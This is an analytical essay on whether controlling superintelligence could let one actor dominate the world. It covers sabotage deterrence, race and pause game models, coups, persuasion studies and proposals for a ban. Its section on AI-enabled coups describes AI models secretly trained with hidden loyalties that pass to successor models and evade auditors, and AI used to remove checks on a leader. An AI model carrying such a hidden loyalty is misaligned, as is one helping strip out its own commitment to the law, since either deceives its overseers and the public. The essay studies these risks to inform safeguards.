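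In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that victims could reliably identify their attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, and sabotage ruins a project whoever is responsible. That is true, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited attacks to act as warnings, and a government can't respond properly to a warning if it doesn't know who sent it. It might even retaliate against the wrong country.

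Detection is a harder problem. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI takes over research gradually, so a country can approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. General improvements in programming also help with AI research, so a project can move closer to automated research without aiming for it. And if an intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, outsiders might not notice in time. A rival could use threats to force a country to accept inspections, but the threats aren't credible unless the rival can already see what the country is doing.

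Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They add that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They didn't specify how destructive, and no country has taken down the American power grid.

The evidence from 2026 favours Abecassis on thresholds. Anthropic's AI had taken over more and more of the company's research without any obvious moment for a rival to act, and METR needed eleven weeks inside the company to estimate the speed-up. Foreign spies might see documents that METR didn't, but they would have to interpret them without help from Anthropic's staff.

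Even an attack on the right project at the right time might not stop it. Abecassis notes that developers can restore a saved copy of a model if someone corrupts its training. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that protecting everything would take a long time. They also think a country that hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate would reveal hostile intentions.

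A delay might be enough to prevent domination. If China is a few months behind the United States, an attack that delays the American projects by six months could remove their lead, as long as China's own projects continue. The United States would probably try to prevent that by attacking China's projects in return. In the war games Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly.

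Abecassis doubts that the prospect of a delay would deter a government that thought it could win permanent dominance. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, similarly argue that a country would lose about as much by stopping its project as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well keep going and hope. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten something worse, and the dispute could then grow into a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still push a determined country towards less dangerous methods.

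Mazarr and his colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other's research for signs that it must attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that their proposals would reduce it. They are right that the temptation to attack would exist without the doctrine. But their proposals would also keep projects vulnerable, and Mazarr would rather make an attack pointless. He wants the United States and China to stay roughly level in AI, protect and disperse their data centres, and promise not to attack each other's projects.

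Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. That resilience could keep the peace if both countries stay level, but it makes a country that pulls ahead harder to stop.

### Promises not to dominate

A leader could also try to remove its rivals' reason to attack by promising not to use superintelligence against them, but Patell and Guest explain why rivals would find this hard to believe. Breaking a promise normally damages a government's reputation and loses it some cooperation from other countries, but a government that could dominate the world might not care. Its intentions could also change if different people took office or if the same people found that conquest had become easy.

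The leader could try to make the promise harder to break. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without that rule. Rivals would still need a way to check that the AI had this rule and would follow it.

Patell and Guest think weaker assurances might be enough in practice. A rival may not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would use it. Some reassurance could then make war look riskier than waiting, and the reassurance would need to last only until the rival expected to catch up. But a convincing false promise would be very useful to a leader who intends to dominate, because the rival might give up its only chance to act.

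### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous on the very assumptions used to justify it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

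Any rival that understood the stakes would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence. A country could race without a serious risk of war only in three situations:

- Its rivals don't realise what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing, and the country has no need to race against them.
- It keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, because the project would need huge data centres and many people.
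- Its rivals think they can win. The race would then be so close that nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

If rivals can steal the leader's work, they keep up and the leader gains little. Better security could prevent the theft, but it would also give rivals more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also warn that only very fast progress could put one country decisively ahead, and that such progress would make the AI harder to control. If the country did keep control, they add, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower the rest of the country.

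Many supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, the paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the argument works only with these values.)

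Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is more than one-ninth, or about 11 percent, so countries could cooperate even if inspections were quite unreliable. But the threshold depends on the points assigned to each outcome. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each country would have to be more than 50 percent confident in the other. If mutual restraint were worth less than the 2 points for racing alone, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

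How much a country gains by racing alone is therefore crucial. If alignment worked, the danger of losing control of the AI would disappear, so racing alone would look more attractive. The dangers of war and of concentrated power at home would remain, but a ruler who expected to hold that power might not see its concentration as a danger.

### A game about a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed game to work out when two countries, a front-runner and a laggard, would pause out of self-interest. Each country chooses once whether to race or pause. Pausing means putting safety ahead of speed.

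A country that wins safely gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage. The domination claim corresponds to W = 1, which leaves the loser with nothing. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, in which case both countries get −C.

The game also includes a measure of uncertainty, σ, which affects only how predictable the winner is. When σ is small, a slight advantage in capability or speed almost decides the outcome. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas someone always does.

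Take two evenly matched countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, and racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

That is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6. A mutual pause is then stable, because neither country gains by breaking it. Defeat is scored 0 and victory 1, so losing control has to be at least about 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

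Even when a pause would be stable, it may not happen, because a country that expects its rival to race may want to race too. With these numbers, C must be above about 8.9 for pausing to be the best choice whatever the rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both countries pausing and both racing are each stable outcomes, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. Below 1.6, both countries race.

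| Evenly matched countries | C needed for a stable mutual pause | C needed to pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A pause is easier to sustain if winning the race brings less power or if the winner is harder to predict. Governments that believe the winner would dominate the others are therefore the least likely to pause, unless they are also very afraid of losing control.

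A clear lead makes a pause harder for the laggard to accept. If W = 1, σ = 0.1, and the front-runner would win 90 percent of the time when both paused, a mutual pause is stable only if C is at least 3.7. When C is between about 1 and 3.7, the front-runner pauses but the laggard races, because racing gives it a much better chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual pause is limited but growing as people worry more about losing control. They cite polls, expert warnings and the safety institutes that several governments have set up. Most of this evidence concerns public opinion and official statements, and it doesn't show that any government would give up a race it thought it could win.

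The game is also less relevant to an aligned superintelligence than its title suggests, because the only reason to pause is the risk of losing control. A country that could race without that risk would do so however large C was. The pause also differs from a ban, since one country still ends up with superintelligence. When W = 1 and the countries are evenly matched, a successful mutual pause leaves each with a 50 percent chance of total defeat. A country facing those odds might want to attack its rival instead, but the game doesn't include that option.

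### When rivals would hold back

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that if the United States enters an AI race, it could lose to China, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. They are unsure how likely a preventive war is. They find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

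One reason rivals might not act is that they don't believe the domination claim. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Rendall and colleagues also see little public sign that China is racing to build it. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts generally expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This scepticism makes war less likely for now, but if the claim is true, China might recognise the danger too late.

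Speed could have the same effect. An intelligence explosion with r at 3 could be over in about 81 days. A government that took a month to notice and two months to decide would be too late. Other countries can see a large data centre from space, but they can't see whether the AI inside is answering customers' questions or designing its successor. A slower explosion would give rivals more time to attack, but also more time to catch up. The check is therefore weakest when the explosion is fast and secret, which is also when a leader is most likely to gain a decisive advantage.

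Fear of retaliation could stop even a rival that had the evidence and time to act. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. In 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test and decided against it, even though China couldn't yet have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. An attack on American or Chinese data centres today would be far riskier. A rival might reasonably keep putting off an attack, especially if it hoped to catch up by copying the leader.

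Delaney has estimated the probabilities, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that these threats and attacks slow AI by six months or more.

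By his own definitions, though, the first two conditions are enough for a six-month delay, and their combined probability is 42 percent. The 25 percent figure is the chance that both hold and the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17 percent, China attacks and the United States refuses to give in. These are one researcher's guesses, and Patell and Guest note that experts differ dramatically on how likely a preventive war is. His guesses still imply that rivals might well prevent a monopoly, and that a substantial part of that chance involves a conflict between nuclear powers.

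Whether that is better than domination depends on how bad each would be. Delaney points out that someone who mainly fears nuclear war should want protected data centres and believable promises of restraint. Someone who thinks the world badly needs a pause might accept some risk of war to get one, and prefer data centres in remote places, where a rival could destroy them without killing many people. Under either policy, a rival that overestimated the leader's AI could still start a nuclear war to prevent a domination that was never possible.

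## Whether the controller would face checks at home

A controller with nothing to fear from abroad might still face judges, legislators and soldiers who refused to obey. The sixth step of the domination claim is that none of them would restrain the controller. This step doesn't require a lead over other countries. A president could escape every check at home with AI no better than China's, if that AI was much better than what domestic opponents could use.

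### Why rulers need people who can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Less than three hours later, the 190 legislators who had got into the chamber voted unanimously to end it. The general commanding the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he hadn't carried out the order. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Although Yoon was their lawful commander, he depended on them to clear the building.

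Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse an order, carry it out badly or warn somebody. A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. If it needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. With only ten people, the chance is about 90 percent.

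An obedient AI workforce could let a ruler rely on only a handful of people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and predicts that AI will make large undertakings possible without big human teams. The leaders of such projects would then no longer have to convince a workforce that the work was acceptable.

Soldiers each judge an order for themselves, so a few may refuse even if most obey, and the first refusals can encourage others. Copies of one AI model would tend to judge the order the same way, so they would probably all obey or all refuse. Replacing soldiers with AI would therefore leave one check instead of many independent ones. That check could be more reliable than any human army if the developer had trained the model well, but otherwise there might be no check at all.

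Workers also have a slower influence, through the taxes they pay. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of the American government's revenue, which gives the government a selfish reason to keep people healthy and employed. That reason would weaken if most revenue came from AI companies. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable to their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that modern democracies depend on unusual conditions that may not last.

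The resource curse isn't inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens heavily. A country that automated its economy would also keep its courts and elections at first. But citizens who couldn't strike effectively or withhold much tax would have less power to resist a leader who attacked those institutions.

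### Three risk factors

Forethought's report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development. It identifies three ways such AI could help a small group seize a state.

The first is open loyalty to one leader. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a reasonable argument for making military AI follow presidential orders. Developers might train the AI to obey both the president and the law without specifying which takes priority. With today's military AI, human operators decide whether an order is legal, so removing them would remove that judgement unless developers built it into the AI. Forethought expects considerable public pressure to build it in, but thinks a war or other emergency could lead to rushed decisions.

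The second is hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve an institution but secretly works for somebody else. A company's chief executive could tell the AI that builds the next model to give it a hidden loyalty, and each model could pass that loyalty to its successor. The army might eventually buy one of these models. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their goals until a particular signal appears. In 2025, Forethought considered this kind of deception crude and easy to discover, but it worries that a leading company's AI could become better at hiding loyalties than outside auditors' AI is at finding them.

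The third is exclusive access, which could give a few people much better advice on law, politics and military planning than anyone who might oppose them would have. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. If AI also replaced most of a company's researchers, hardly anyone outside senior management would need access to the best model, and the managers might be able to hide how capable it was.

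These factors can reinforce one another. For example, AI that openly obeys a chief executive inside a company would be a convenient tool for planting hidden loyalties in the systems the company sells.

A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and says a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. But those battalions usually succeeded because the rest of the army stood aside. Soldiers in mature democracies mostly stay loyal to their institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same, so a president with a few robot battalions might still have to fight a large human army.

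Robot soldiers would also take time to build, so for perhaps several years after the first superintelligence, its controller would have a superhuman planner but a mostly human army. Software could replace officials and analysts sooner. The early danger to a democracy would therefore come more from surveillance, selective prosecution and control of the bureaucracy than from a coup by robot soldiers.

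### A company and its government

A company's leaders start without an army, under a government that has one. The government can arrest them, seize their data centres or cut off their electricity. To overpower it, they would have to hide their strength or make the government depend on them.

Forethought describes a company that automates its own work, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons. The government seems unlikely to wait that long, since factories on that scale are visible and take years to build. A company that kept its best AI to itself and quickly developed unfamiliar weapons would give less warning. Cotra thinks this is plausible if AI progresses fast enough, but the company would still have to make the weapons somewhere.

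The government's dependence on one company's AI seems more dangerous to me than a secret army built by the company, because the government itself would pay for it. Cotra imagines an army and police force that rely entirely on one company's AI. If that AI were loyal to the company's chief executive, she writes, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the government.

A dispute in 2026 showed how a government might respond to this kind of dependence. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full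 court to rehear the case.

The courts disagreed. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

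The dispute is good evidence that a government can put heavy pressure on a leading AI company, and that the company will look to the courts for protection. It is weaker evidence about a company with superintelligence, which might have other ways to resist. If the controller is a head of government, such pressure could remove a check, because Anthropic was trying to limit what the state could do with its AI. A state strong enough to stop a company from seizing power may also be able to force it to cooperate.

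Governments also have to want to use their power. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, describes a "morally binding" commitment that the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September. The commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Görgen criticizes the agreement, but if his description is right, it would do little to reveal a hidden loyalty or an unusually capable internal model.

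One reader of Cotra's essay thought the government was more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, than to let one overpower it. Nationalisation would stop an ambitious chief executive from controlling the AI, but it would give that control to a head of government.

Boards and employees might restrain a chief executive before the government had to. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff could have used the same threat against an executive. It was powerful because OpenAI couldn't easily replace them, which would no longer be true if AI did the research.

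### Heads of government and autocrats

An elected head of government already commands the armed forces and can legally require most officials to obey. The remaining obstacles are courts, legislatures, elections and the possibility that officials will refuse. Courts can declare an order illegal, but they rely on other people to enforce their judgments. Legislatures can withhold money or remove the leader from office. The South Korean National Assembly's vote in 2024 ended martial law because soldiers and officials accepted the result.

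AI could weaken these checks without an obvious coup. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With AI investigators, a leader could search every opponent's taxes, permits and old messages for offences, while leaving supporters alone. Officials can now refuse to take part or tell a journalist, but a leader could replace them with AI systems that would do neither. Forethought is especially concerned about such replacements in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

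An intelligence explosion that lasted months could begin and end between two elections. A leader would still have to hold the next election, rig it or cancel it. Cancelling it would be risky if the army were mostly human, so the leader might prefer to win through better strategy and propaganda.

An autocrat faces fewer formal limits but still has to worry about colleagues. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. AI that watched the generals and could replace their troops would make the ruler much safer. But someone would have to build that AI, and a ruler who had suppressed independent experts and journalists might find it especially hard to tell whether the AI was secretly loyal to its builders.

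An autocrat's main difficulty would be abroad. To gain an unchecked, decisive advantage, an autocratic government would have to overtake the democracies in AI and then overcome their nuclear deterrent.

### One author's estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a probability of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Nonplus posts on the forum LessWrong, and the essay also appeared in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November.

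Heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or an elected leader allies with a top AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a company's government would probably notice its growing power and could stop it.

An alliance between a leader and a company is worrying because each could supply what the other lacks. A president has soldiers and legal authority but may not know how to make AI personally loyal or check that it is. A company has that expertise but can't command the army. If they worked together, they would also stop acting as checks on each other, since the government would no longer restrain the company or have its requests refused.

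These numbers are one author's judgements, with wide ranges. They combine gut estimates with the output of a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The 23 percent also isn't a direct estimate of whether the domination claim is true, because it includes the chance that somebody tries to take control. It could be low even if command of superintelligence would let anyone who wanted to dominate do so. World domination by a large democratic government wouldn't count toward the figure if more than 25 people shared control of that government.

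### Winning consent

A leader who could persuade people wouldn't have to overpower them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each effect with that of a chat about a non-political topic.

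The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three came back for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's additional effect |
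|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

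AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

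Most of the effect had faded when 2,782 participants rated the policies again five to ten months later. AI's effect in these conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers detected no lasting effect on donations.

Persuasion may be much weaker when people don't notice it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla describe an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Users who rarely mentioned the policy would have seen few of the chatbot's arguments. A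 more aggressive chatbot might have had more effect, but its users would also have been more likely to notice.

These results suggest that a leader with much better AI than the opposition could gain an advantage in a close election, especially by reaching voters shortly before they vote. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in two experiments with 19,145 people, that recent models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But moving someone a few points on an agreement scale doesn't necessarily change their vote, and most voters won't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot unless someone pays them. An opposition with comparable AI could also answer the leader's arguments.

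Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access among campaigns might not be enough, because the company that supplies the AI can decide which positions it will argue for. Knowing what a chatbot is trying to do could give voters some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. A label made little difference, but disclosing the chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its effect on every issue by an estimated 2 points or more. A leader who controlled the chatbots could leave out that disclosure.

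No experiment has tested whether AI can persuade a population to give up elections, or a general to break the law. Superintelligence might find methods far better than giving people more facts. But on present evidence, a leader who wanted lasting consent to a dictatorship would have to keep persuading people, and they would know it was happening. A leader whose police and army could operate without people might not need that consent.

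### Who could remove the proposed checks

Forethought and Cotra want developers to train AI to obey the law even when the person in charge tells it not to. Under the definition of an aligned system, such an AI would not be fully aligned with a controller who wanted to break the law. So the premise that a superintelligence obeys its controller assumes that nobody has built in this restraint, or that the controller has removed it.

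The law is often unclear in the situations that matter most. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may give contradictory orders and each claim to be acting legally. Some steps towards dictatorship, such as aggressive lobbying, may also be legal. In an autocracy the ruler can change the law, so an AI that obeyed the law would restrain almost everyone except the ruler. An AI that obeys the law protects a democracy better against a sudden, obvious coup than against a leader who changes the rules gradually.

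Another proposal is to give courts, legislatures and opposition parties AI as good as the executive's. The Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar, interviewed by Zershaaneh Qureshi, favours giving several branches of government access to the best systems. Legislators could use them to examine a thousand-page emergency order overnight or look for signs of selective prosecution. But if every branch used a model from the same company, one hidden loyalty could compromise them all. For this reason, Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers.

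Cotra proposes requiring any company that uses a model internally to offer it for sale to everyone. This would make it hard for executives to keep exclusive access, and rivals could use the same AI to defend themselves. A company that owned most of the chips would still have an advantage, because it could run far more copies than its customers. The rule would also spread dangerous abilities. Under the rule, while selected organisations were using Claude Mythos Preview to repair their software, Anthropic couldn't have used the model internally without also offering it to people who wanted to attack that software.

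A third party would have to verify that companies follow both of Cotra's proposals, since outsiders can't tell from a company's products whether it has a better unreleased model or has secretly trained its AI to obey the chief executive.

| Check | Who could remove or weaken it |
|---|---|
| AI that obeys the law | The developer's leaders, by retraining it, or a government that demands exceptions or changes the law |
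| Audits for hidden loyalties | The developer, by limiting auditors' access, or a government that stops requiring audits |
| AI for several branches of government | The executive, by restricting access on security grounds, or the supplier, by providing a weaker model |
| Sale of all internal models | The company, by concealing a model, or a government that grants exemptions |
| Several suppliers and shared command of military AI | The head of government, through purchasing decisions and appointments |

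A company's leaders would have to deceive or defeat the government to remove most of these checks, while a head of government could remove several by using powers the office already has. The checks are therefore more likely to stop a chief executive than a president, and least likely to stop an autocrat, who might never allow them.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but gives reasons why they would still help. Many people might seize power if an easy opportunity came up but wouldn't spend years creating one. Other powerful people would object to losing their own share of control. Forethought also argues that a government can't change a company's terms of service by itself. That protection looks weaker after the Pentagon dispute, in which the government refused the terms Anthropic wanted and penalised the company. The government could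 also turn to a supplier with fewer objections.

The order in which a leader would have to remove the checks also matters. Someone who wanted to make a law-abiding AI personally loyal would need engineers to retrain it, who could refuse or report the attempt. If AI had replaced the engineers, the leader would have to ask the AI to help remove its own commitment to the law. Forethought wants AI systems to refuse such requests and developers to keep records of them. These safeguards could protect a democracy even after AI had replaced most of the people whose cooperation a leader once needed, but only if developers put them in place before handing the work over to AI.

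## How much of the claim a permanent ban needs

People could have good reason to ban superintelligence even if it would never let anyone rule the world. A president who used it to escape all control by courts and voters would be a disaster for that country, even if foreign armies could still resist. How much of the domination claim a permanent ban needs depends on which outcome its supporters want to prevent and why they think the danger will never pass.

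### Four outcomes

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe an extreme case as one in which AI enables one actor or a small group to severely disempower most people, under an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Somebody has to gain the power, use it against the majority and then entrench it. A decisive strategic advantage is only one way to do this. Stead and Hobbs also list coups, control over what people know, and governments' dependence on a company that supplies essential AI.

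| Outcome | Does it need a decisive strategic advantage? | Could it justify a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| One controller of the world | Yes, unless everyone else submits voluntarily | Yes, more easily than any other outcome |
| A few controllers who restrain each other but no one else | No | Yes, if they could entrench themselves |
| Domination within one country | No | Perhaps, but narrower remedies might be enough |
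| Gradual loss of influence by most people | No | Yes in its worst form, but the ban would have to cover weaker AI too |

Control of the whole world by one person is the only outcome that depends on all six steps, and it would also be the hardest to undo. Regimes have often changed because the ruler died or because officials wanted something different. With AGI, a dictator's aims could outlast the dictator. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* explains that AGI could do all the work an institution needs to survive, so the institution would no longer rely on people whose goals differ from its founder's.

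A few controllers could dominate everyone else without having overwhelming power over each other. Suppose the American president, the Chinese leader and the head of one company each command a superintelligence, and each can retaliate against the other two. None of them has a decisive strategic advantage, yet most of the world's people might have no say over their future. During the Cold War, nuclear deterrence helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other, but it didn't protect Hungary, where Soviet troops crushed an uprising in 1956. Evidence that rivals copy AI within months therefore weakens the case for a ban less than it weakens the claim that one controller would dominate, because fast copying among three controllers wouldn't help anyone else.

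Someone could dominate one country without a lead over others. That alone wouldn't disempower most of humanity, since even China and India each have only about 17 percent of the world's population. 80,000 Hours notes that someone who seized one institution might still be a long way from making all the important decisions about the future. Rules for military AI and audits for hidden loyalties address this domestic danger more directly than a ban on superintelligence, and would require giving up much less. But an autocrat would probably refuse to adopt them, so a worldwide ban might protect the autocrat's subjects better if other countries could enforce it there.

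### Losing influence without a takeover

Most people could also lose their influence without anybody seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how steady improvements in AI could cause this, even if each system did what its owner wanted. Labour income accounts for about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending for around 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to produce what those people want. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose out to those that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make AI still more necessary.

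In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live better than today while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction, so an outcome that starts out milder than dictatorship might end up worse.

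A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would protect people's standard of living, but it would also give the government more power over them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he expects conflict and organised resistance, which might change or reverse AI's course. He also expects people to react to what they believe is coming, just as a bank can fail because enough customers think it will and withdraw their money. In the same way, the expectation of superintelligence could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before anyone built superintelligence.

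He is probably right that people would resist, but their success would depend on when they started. Workers can strike while employers still need them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, so people who waited for proof of the danger might have little left to bargain with.

### Never, or not yet

One controller could dominate the world only with a large enough lead, and a ruler could dominate a democracy only if its institutions failed to prevent it. If these dangers are the reasons for a ban, they support a ban only until leads are smaller and institutions are stronger.

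Several proposals take this approach. The AI Futures Project proposes a delay called Plan A. In its scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the group's forecast that under Plan A, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power by 2035. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. Their main reason is misalignment, but they say governments may also want to address the concentration of power before lifting the halt.

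Waiting helps only if people use the time to prepare. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. Afterwards, the leader would know it was ahead and have much less reason to sign.

Waiting also has a cost. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone, then increases life expectancy if

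(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. When Bostrom allows the risk to fall over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. In his model, never launching is best only if the risk starts out extremely high and hardly falls. The case for a permanent ban depends on a similar assumption about domination, namely that no later discovery or institution would make the power safe.

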